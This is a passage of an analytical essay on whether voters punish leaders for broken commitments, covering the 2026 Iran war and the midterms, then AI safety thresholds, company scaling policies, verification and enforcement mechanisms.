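Early in the war, there was good reason to think voters would forget it. Council on Foreign Relations' *Will Operation Epic Fury Affect the Midterm Elections* (the title uses the Pentagon's name for the campaign) argued that voters care far more about events at home, and that even a decisive victory would not change this. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 and lost the next election. The article made an exception for a war that lasted longer than Trump promised. By early June, Republican candidates were worried about a longer war too. Ashley Hinson, running for the Senate in Iowa, said it would be "a political liability for us", as quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do Voters Think of Operation Epic Fury After Three Months*.

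The Iran war was 35 weeks old on election day, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They had gained seven Senate seats by the morning after, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war" (Scribner, 2026, *Vance says the Iran war cost Republicans the midterms*). Vance had motives for blaming the war, since he may run for president in 2028 and Trump said he had known about Vance's doubts from the beginning. Trump called the statement "largely true", which is somewhat better evidence because he had ordered the war. But he may also have preferred to attribute the loss to a decision he was proud of rather than to prices or corruption.

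In NBC's exit poll, 74 percent of voters called the Iran war a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 63 percent said attacking Iran was the wrong decision, according to Alaska Native News' *With 74% of Voters Saying Iran War Was Big Factor in Midterms* (2026). No exit poll has ever shown North Korea mattering nearly as much to voters.

The war nonetheless changed fewer votes than the 74 percent figure suggests. Democrats won 63 percent of that group. ABC's results by sex imply that they won about 54 percent of all voters, so they must have won fewer than three in ten of the remaining 26 percent. Voters who said the war mattered little were mostly Republicans, and many who called it a major factor were probably Democrats who would have voted against Trump's party anyway.

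The war ranked lower on other questions. Farrow and colleagues reported that 34 percent of House voters called it crucial, compared with 49 percent for the cost of living and 55 percent for government corruption. Asked to choose one top issue, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Even a small effect could have decided the Ohio Senate race, however. Suppose the war made 3 percent of voters switch from the Republicans to the Democrats, which is about one in eleven of those who called it crucial. That would add 6 points to the Democrats' margin. They won the seat by just under 5 points, so they would have lost it without that shift. The 3 percent is a guess, but a modest one. A comparable guess for North Korea in 2012 gave only half a percent of the vote.

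Trump did not regain public support after the election. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week later, 71 percent of Americans wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*).

### Broken words and unwanted wars

If voters punish presidents more for unwanted wars than for threats they don't carry out, Trump should have lost more public support by fighting Iran than Obama did by not striking Syria. The table shows the main figures.

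| | Syria, 2013 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the president did | Dropped a planned strike for a removal deal | Bombed three sites in one night | Fought a war that was 35 weeks old at the midterms |
| Public for and against force | 36% to 51% | 44% to 56% | 44% to 56% in the first week |
| Rating on the issue | 41% satisfied, then 33 to 35% | 44% confident in August | About a third confident in March |
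| Overall approval | Middle 40s before and after | 42%, then 41% | 37% in June, a record low in August |

Ratings on the issue alone give the prediction little support. The share of Americans satisfied with Obama on Syria was about as low as the share who approved of Trump on Iran. Because Obama was more popular overall, his Syria rating was about 10 points below his overall approval, while Trump's Iran rating was close to his. The questions differed, and most of the dissatisfaction with Obama predates the deal, but these figures give no reason to think that voters judged Trump's war more harshly than Obama's lapse.

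The two cases differ much more in how far the damage spread. Dissatisfaction over Syria barely changed Obama's overall approval. The Iran war affected even people who do not follow foreign policy, because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the world's oil. Gasoline averaged more than $4 a gallon in July, and about four in ten Americans called its cost a major source of stress, up from three in ten in February, according to PBS News' *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted*. High gasoline prices remind voters of a war every week, whereas voters can punish a broken threat only if they remember it. Institute for Global Affairs' *War President* (2026) found that in April, 79 percent said the war affected the cost of living and 36 percent said it greatly affected whom they would support in elections.

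The two Iranian campaigns compare better with each other than with Syria, because they shared a president, an enemy and an aim, and the public opposed both by 56 to 44 percent. The first campaign barely moved Trump's approval, while the second contributed to the loss of Congress. Opposition to using force therefore cannot explain the difference. The second campaign lasted months, killed Americans and raised prices. This fits a narrower version of the prediction better: voters punish a long war that hurts them more than they punish a broken threat, but they may forgive a short strike they dislike. Jewish Virtual Library's *American Public Opinion Toward War with Iran* shows that 61 percent of voters in a Fox News poll in May wanted a limited time frame for the war.

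Public approval of Trump's handling of North Korea rose sharply when he turned from threats to a summit with Kim Jong Un. He announced a deal with Iran on 14 June 2026, but *War with No Rally* found that such diplomacy did not raise his approval. By the time of the deal, the war had already raised prices, and the fighting soon resumed.

All this counts against the idea that public threats bind presidents. Trager and Vavreck's respondents did prefer a president who kept his promise and lost a war to one who broke it, but they did not have to pay higher gas prices because of that war. After 2026, a president thinking only of votes has more reason to fear fighting a long war than failing to enforce a red line.

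### Objections to the comparison

We cannot tell from three episodes how voters generally behave, because the episodes differed in too many ways. Obama faced a civil war in which Americans saw few interests of their own. Iran could raise the price of oil, which neither Syria nor North Korea could do. A war in Korea might have killed far more people than the one in Iran. Inflation, tariffs and a corruption issue all hurt Trump's party in 2026, and voters would have felt some anger over gasoline even without the war, though probably less.

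Partisanship also affects the figures. In Pew's March survey, 90 percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of the war, while about seven in ten Republicans approved. Many of those Democrats would have disapproved of anything he did. In 2013 the parties were less divided on the likely results of attacking Syria, as 77 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats expected a backlash against the United States in the region. Republican voters therefore partly agreed with the policy Obama chose, while Democratic voters overwhelmingly rejected Trump's.

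Presidents also choose which lines to enforce. Trump probably attacked Iran partly because he expected the war to be short, with few losses, while every president expected a war with North Korea to be terrible. If so, the Iran war did Trump less political damage than a war in Korea would have done to a president. Similarly, backing down did Obama little political damage partly because Russia offered him a deal, and a president without such an offer might have suffered more.

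The polls also reflect only what voters have experienced so far. Trump told voters during the campaign that higher gasoline prices were "a small price to pay" for keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. If Iran had built and used a bomb, Americans would have judged a president who failed to stop it far more harshly than they judged Trump for the war. Presidents who tolerated North Korea's weapons have escaped that judgment because North Korea has never used one.

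## Whether governments would pay a price for ignoring AI thresholds

An AI threshold is a level of AI capability or risk that a government or company has said must not be passed, or must trigger a stated response. US presidents called a North Korean bomb unacceptable and then tolerated it, so a government might expect equally little domestic backlash for ignoring an AI threshold. But governments have declared very few. Companies wrote most existing thresholds, and campaigners, legislators and scholars have proposed most of the others.

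### Who has promised what

| Who and when | What would cross the line | Promised or proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safety policies, since 2023 | A model reaches a dangerous level of capability | The company adds safeguards |
| 16 AI companies in Seoul, May 2024 | A model poses risks the company considers intolerable | The company does not develop or deploy it |
| 27 countries and the European Union in Seoul, May 2024 | Left for later | None |
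| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Left for governments to agree | Governments enforce an international agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Someone builds superintelligent AI or a system with listed "precursor" traits | US law forbids it |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | A rival state tries to dominate others through AI | Other states sabotage the attempt |

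Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy on AI thresholds in September 2023. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches a given level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

Companies can easily change these promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. A hostile newsletter article, techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, argues that version 3.0 removed the only commitment that really bound the company, a promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In the school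 example, this would be like letting the pupils write the phone rule and reword it before anyone broke it. A company that rewrites a promise before breaking it never has a visible breach, whereas Bush told reporters after North Korea's first test that his old statement still stood.

In May 2024, 16 companies made the nearest thing to a promise to stop when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

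In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it.

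Only *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed anything like a threat of war. It argued that states could deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. There seems to be no public record of a government threatening another with a stated consequence for reaching an AI capability. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow Chinese AI. But it imposed those restrictions immediately instead of warning what it would do if China crossed a line, so no president had a threat to back down from.

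An American president therefore has no AI threat of this kind to abandon, and so faces no audience cost. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If a powerful AI system caused serious harm, voters could punish him for the outcome, which would be an incompetence cost, but not for breaking a promise, since he never made one. The comparison with North Korea is useful for considering what would happen if a president did declare a limit and then let a company or another country pass it.

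### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its shares began trading nine days later and closed their first day up 17 percent, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

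The rise is weak evidence that nobody punishes a company for passing a threshold. The threshold triggers safeguards but doesn't commit Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic broke no promise by reaching it. Investors also want different things from voters. They want revenue, and some may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's models were improving quickly. A voter worried about losing control of AI could see the same filing as bad news.

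The share price can't show how investors reacted to the disclosure, because Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly before it. Economists could measure how South Korean shares moved after a nuclear test because they had the previous day's price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each after the disclosure, so that price may already have included a discount for the threshold. The 17 percent first-day rise measures only how much more the market paid than the first buyers did. A rise of that size is ordinary, since the average is a little under 20 percent in the records of Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has tracked American offerings since 1980.

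Other factors also affected the offering. Anthropic had announced its confidential draft filing in June, five months before the disclosure. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note for investors, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, 80 percent of it from businesses, and treated the company's undisclosed gross margin as a central uncertainty. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it by 4 December. Swings that large would make a modest penalty for reaching a threshold impossible to detect.

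### Public worry and the 2026 midterms

Far more Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer.

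In an AP-NORC poll in late September, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

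That worry did not make AI a leading issue in the November midterms. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' main priorities. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. When Pew asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, 29 percent named an economic one (Pew Research Center, *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center*, 2026).

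How far AI trailed other issues depends on the question asked. The figures below come from three sources. *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (Navigator Research, 2026) covers likely voters in competitive congressional districts. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes polls by AP-NORC and Gallup.

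| What the pollster asked | AI | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue for Congress, May (Navigator Research) | 1% | 2% |
| What drove their vote, after the election (Cygnal, in Mills) | 1% | – |
| Among the most important issues in their vote, October (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes) | 35% | 64% |
| Extremely important to their vote, October (Gallup, in EconoTimes) | 30%, for data-center construction | 47% |

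Almost nobody names AI when limited to one issue, but about a third do when they can name several. As with North Korea, most people find AI worrying but few put it first.

The 1 percent figures could still understate AI's potential to change votes. In May, more than two months into the war with Iran, only 2 percent of voters in competitive districts chose the conflict as the top issue for Congress. Six months later Vance blamed it for his party's defeat. If one in ten of the voters who named AI as the issue that drove their vote had switched parties over it, 0.1 percent of all votes would have moved. If one in twenty of the 35 percent who called AI important had switched, nearly 2 percent would have moved, enough to decide a close race. None of these polls shows how many people actually switched.

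Voters cared more about the data centers that house AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

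Local ballot measures let voters judge data centers without choosing a party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests that month. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. A president who ignored an AI threshold would probably lose fewer of his own supporters in an ordinary election than in a referendum on AI alone.

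The data center votes show that Americans will act against AI companies when the issue is on the ballot, but not that they would defend a limit on what a model can do. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, which would matter to them even if the computers inside did nothing dangerous. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings and asked why the country needed more of them when their online services already worked well, though Persily thought broader fears about AI influenced these views.

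Politicians seem to expect little punishment in congressional races. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill April Edition* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that only 6 percent thought AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues. Governors had more reason to worry. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, noted that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results don't show whether the change helped. Mamo had not seen their private polling, but the timing suggests they feared voters' anger.

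### Whether voters would notice

Voters would be less likely to notice an AI model passing a threshold than a nuclear test. Seismologists in many countries can confirm an underground explosion within hours, whether or not North Korea admits it. An AI model usually gains an ability gradually, and the company that built it holds most of the evidence. Specialists can dispute whether a test measures the dangerous ability, or whether a model that passes it could do the same thing in the real world. Anthropic relied partly on a forecast to decide that its threshold had been met, so there was no single event for journalists to film or voters to remember.

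The gradual growth of North Korea's arsenal, which drew little public response, is a closer comparison to AI thresholds. A president who called a certain level of AI capability unacceptable might never face hard questions from the press as companies approached and passed it over several years.

An accident or attack involving AI could be as sudden and visible as a nuclear explosion. By then the model responsible might have passed the threshold long before, and many voters would be reacting to the harm rather than to the broken commitment. A president could lose a lot of support, but only the support he lost because opponents could replay his commitment would be an audience cost.

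People have more everyday contact with AI than with North Korean weapons, but this has not made them complacent so far. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, described views of AI becoming more negative as familiarity with it grew. If people were simply getting used to AI, we would expect the opposite, although news about data centers and job losses could also explain the change.

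Concern about human extinction has also risen unevenly. Since 2023 the share of liberals who worry that AI could end humanity has gone from 42 to 61 percent, while the share among conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Trump would lose few votes by disappointing liberals, most of whom already vote against him. A Democratic president who dropped an AI limit would have more to fear, as might any president who lost independents by doing so. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 45 percent of independents called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans.

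### Jobs and distant dangers

AI could affect voters' own lives much more than a North Korean bomb has, so it would probably draw more anger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan worry about spending years learning a trade that AI might eliminate. High gasoline prices kept reminding Americans of the Iran war in 2026, and job losses could do the same for AI.

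But companies' thresholds mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while many voters are thinking about jobs. A model could cause large job losses or pass a safety threshold without doing the other. A president would incur an audience cost over jobs only if he broke a promise to protect them from AI. About eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many say the same of human control of AI. A limit that covered both would therefore matter to more voters than a limit on biological weapons research alone.

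Diffuse anger is also hard to turn into punishment for a specific failure. The voters Mamo met felt that the world was slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Such voters may turn against whoever is in office without remembering what he promised. Obama's red line in Syria was much easier to connect with a particular failure.

### Whom voters would blame

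If an American company crossed an American AI threshold, the president would have a weaker excuse for inaction than he had over North Korea. Unlike North Korea, AI companies operate in the United States, need electricity and building permits there, and answer to American courts. A president could ask Congress for a law, send inspectors or sue. Voters who accepted that North Korea could not be safely disarmed may not accept that the government is unable to regulate an American company.

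More blame could offset less attention. In the earlier North Korea calculation, if half as many people noticed a breach but the share of them who blamed the president doubled, he would still lose 1.8 points of approval on the issue.

The companies would take some of the blame, however. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A president could join the criticism of a company that had crossed his line, and might even gain support by punishing it late. He could also say that China would have built the same system anyway. Fewer than half of adults call competing with China a very important aim of AI policy, so this excuse would probably convince his own supporters more than the country as a whole.

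Voters do not have a party they trust to enforce a limit. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll the same month. Pew Research Center found in July that 51 percent agreed with neither party's AI policies. On Trump's handling of AI, 31 percent approved and 67 percent disapproved. That approval was close to his overall rating of 32 to 36 percent that autumn, so it may mostly show how people felt about him in general.

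A voter who distrusts both parties has little reason to switch between them. Both parties have let North Korean tests pass, but neither yet has a record of declaring AI thresholds and ignoring them. An opposition party could therefore attack the first president to abandon an AI limit without having to explain broken limits of its own, until it won office and abandoned one too.

### What it would cost to enforce a limit

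Halting an American AI project would be far less dangerous than bombing North Korea, so voters would have less reason to forgive a president who failed to act, and a smaller audience cost could make him act. Suppose he values letting a dangerous model go ahead at −10 and halting it at −25, because of lost investment and angry donors. Any audience cost above 15 would then make him halt it. In the earlier example, where the president valued war at −100, the audience cost had to be above 90.

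The public seems willing to accept some delay. EconoTimes reported that 86 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A president would therefore have public support for requiring more testing, but might not have it for enforcing a complete ban.

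Enforcement could still hurt a government politically. Voters care most about the economy, and a long pause could hurt share prices, construction and companies that rely on AI. Mamo doubted that opposition to data centers amounted to a national mandate, because some regions want the investment. The industry also has money to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and its groups supported candidates from both parties. The harm from enforcement falls on a few people who will certainly notice it, whereas the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread across everyone, and people may never see it.

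Enforcing a limit against China would risk retaliation, just as striking North Korea would risk an attack on Seoul. China has nuclear weapons and could answer an attack on its data centers by attacking American ones, or by doing something worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat would make both sides hold back, and they suggest building data centers far from cities to reduce the harm if deterrence failed. But an American president would probably not start a war with China just to avoid embarrassment at home, and Chinese leaders would know that. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, since a president could order it without admitting it. But voters could not then see whether he had kept his word, so audience costs would do little to make him follow through.

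The audience-cost mechanism therefore looks most useful for limits that a government places on its own companies. Such limits are not too burdensome to enforce, and the government has only poor excuses for failing to do so. But breaches are hard to see, and few voters currently treat AI as their top issue. A limit on a foreign government's AI would face both problems, as well as a fear of war.

### Binding a commitment without voters' anger

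A government can make its promises credible without relying on voters to remember them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, it describes installment costs, which a government or company commits to bearing over time. Examples include continuing verification of AI systems and tools for tracking AI chips. It also describes reducible costs, which a government or company incurs up front but can recover depending on what it does later, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to understand.

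One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Toner was on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the time. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which made its claim to care about safety more believable than a press release would have. But the 2022 delay was a sunk cost, so it did little to change the company's later incentives.

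A refundable deposit would change those incentives. Suppose a model has passed a threshold, and a company expects to gain $8 billion by deploying it without the promised safeguards. If the company would forfeit a $10 billion deposit by doing so, it is better off keeping its promise, even if no voter or customer hears about it. The deposit ties the company's hands with money instead of public opinion. It would need to grow as models became more valuable, and someone would have to decide when the company had forfeited it.

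That decision is easiest when whether the trigger has been met is a yes-or-no question. The European Union's AI Act bases its trigger on the amount of computation used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A company can count operations much more easily than it can prove that a model could not help build a weapon.

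But computation is only a proxy for danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the European threshold soon afterwards. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and companies could contest each change. A trigger based on a list of tests would track danger more closely but bring back the arguments over what the tests mean. The best compromise may be a computation trigger that requires outside testing, with the results determining what happens next.

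Fixing the consequence in law makes it harder for a leader to quietly ignore a crossed threshold. Under the European act, regulators can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, required large AI developers to publish their safety policies and comply with them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. But a company could still weaken its policy without penalty if it published the new version and gave its reasons. A $1 million penalty is also very small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

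American law on nuclear tests shows how well an automatic penalty can work. Under a 1994 statute, the president had to impose sanctions on certain countries if they tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan did so in May 1998, and Clinton imposed the sanctions within days of each country's tests. He did not have to decide whether protecting his reputation justified them. Two months later Congress exempted food exports, partly to protect sales by American wheat farmers, and that autumn it let the president waive other sanctions. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

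The statute guaranteed enforcement at first but did not make it last, and it had not deterred either country. An AI law would face the same pressure if its penalties hurt a popular company or an important ally. Still, legislators would have to vote publicly to weaken it, which journalists and opponents could report, whereas a president can decline to act on an old statement without leaving such a record.

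Outside verification would address the problem that the company holds the evidence. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers and published risk reports, but it also allows redactions. The evaluator METR tested this arrangement shortly before the November disclosure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, whereas any government with seismometers can check a nuclear test for itself.

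The reviewer also needs the right to inspect AI systems without the company's permission. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, wants a federal agency that could evaluate the systems before companies deploy them, according to Mills. For the worst outcomes, inspection and penalties have to come before the harm. The same discussion covered lawsuits as an alternative, but Persily thought that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms and not with a risk to human survival, since nobody could collect damages afterwards.

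These devices work best inside a country whose courts can collect a fine or seize a deposit. The United States and China share no such court, and neither would easily let the other's inspectors into its data centers. They could still agree to count advanced chips or declare large training runs, which would at least turn a vague limit into a number that both could check. If one side then exceeded that number, the other would have to choose between imposing sanctions, attempting sabotage and accepting it, as North Korea's neighbors and six American administrations have had to do for thirty years.
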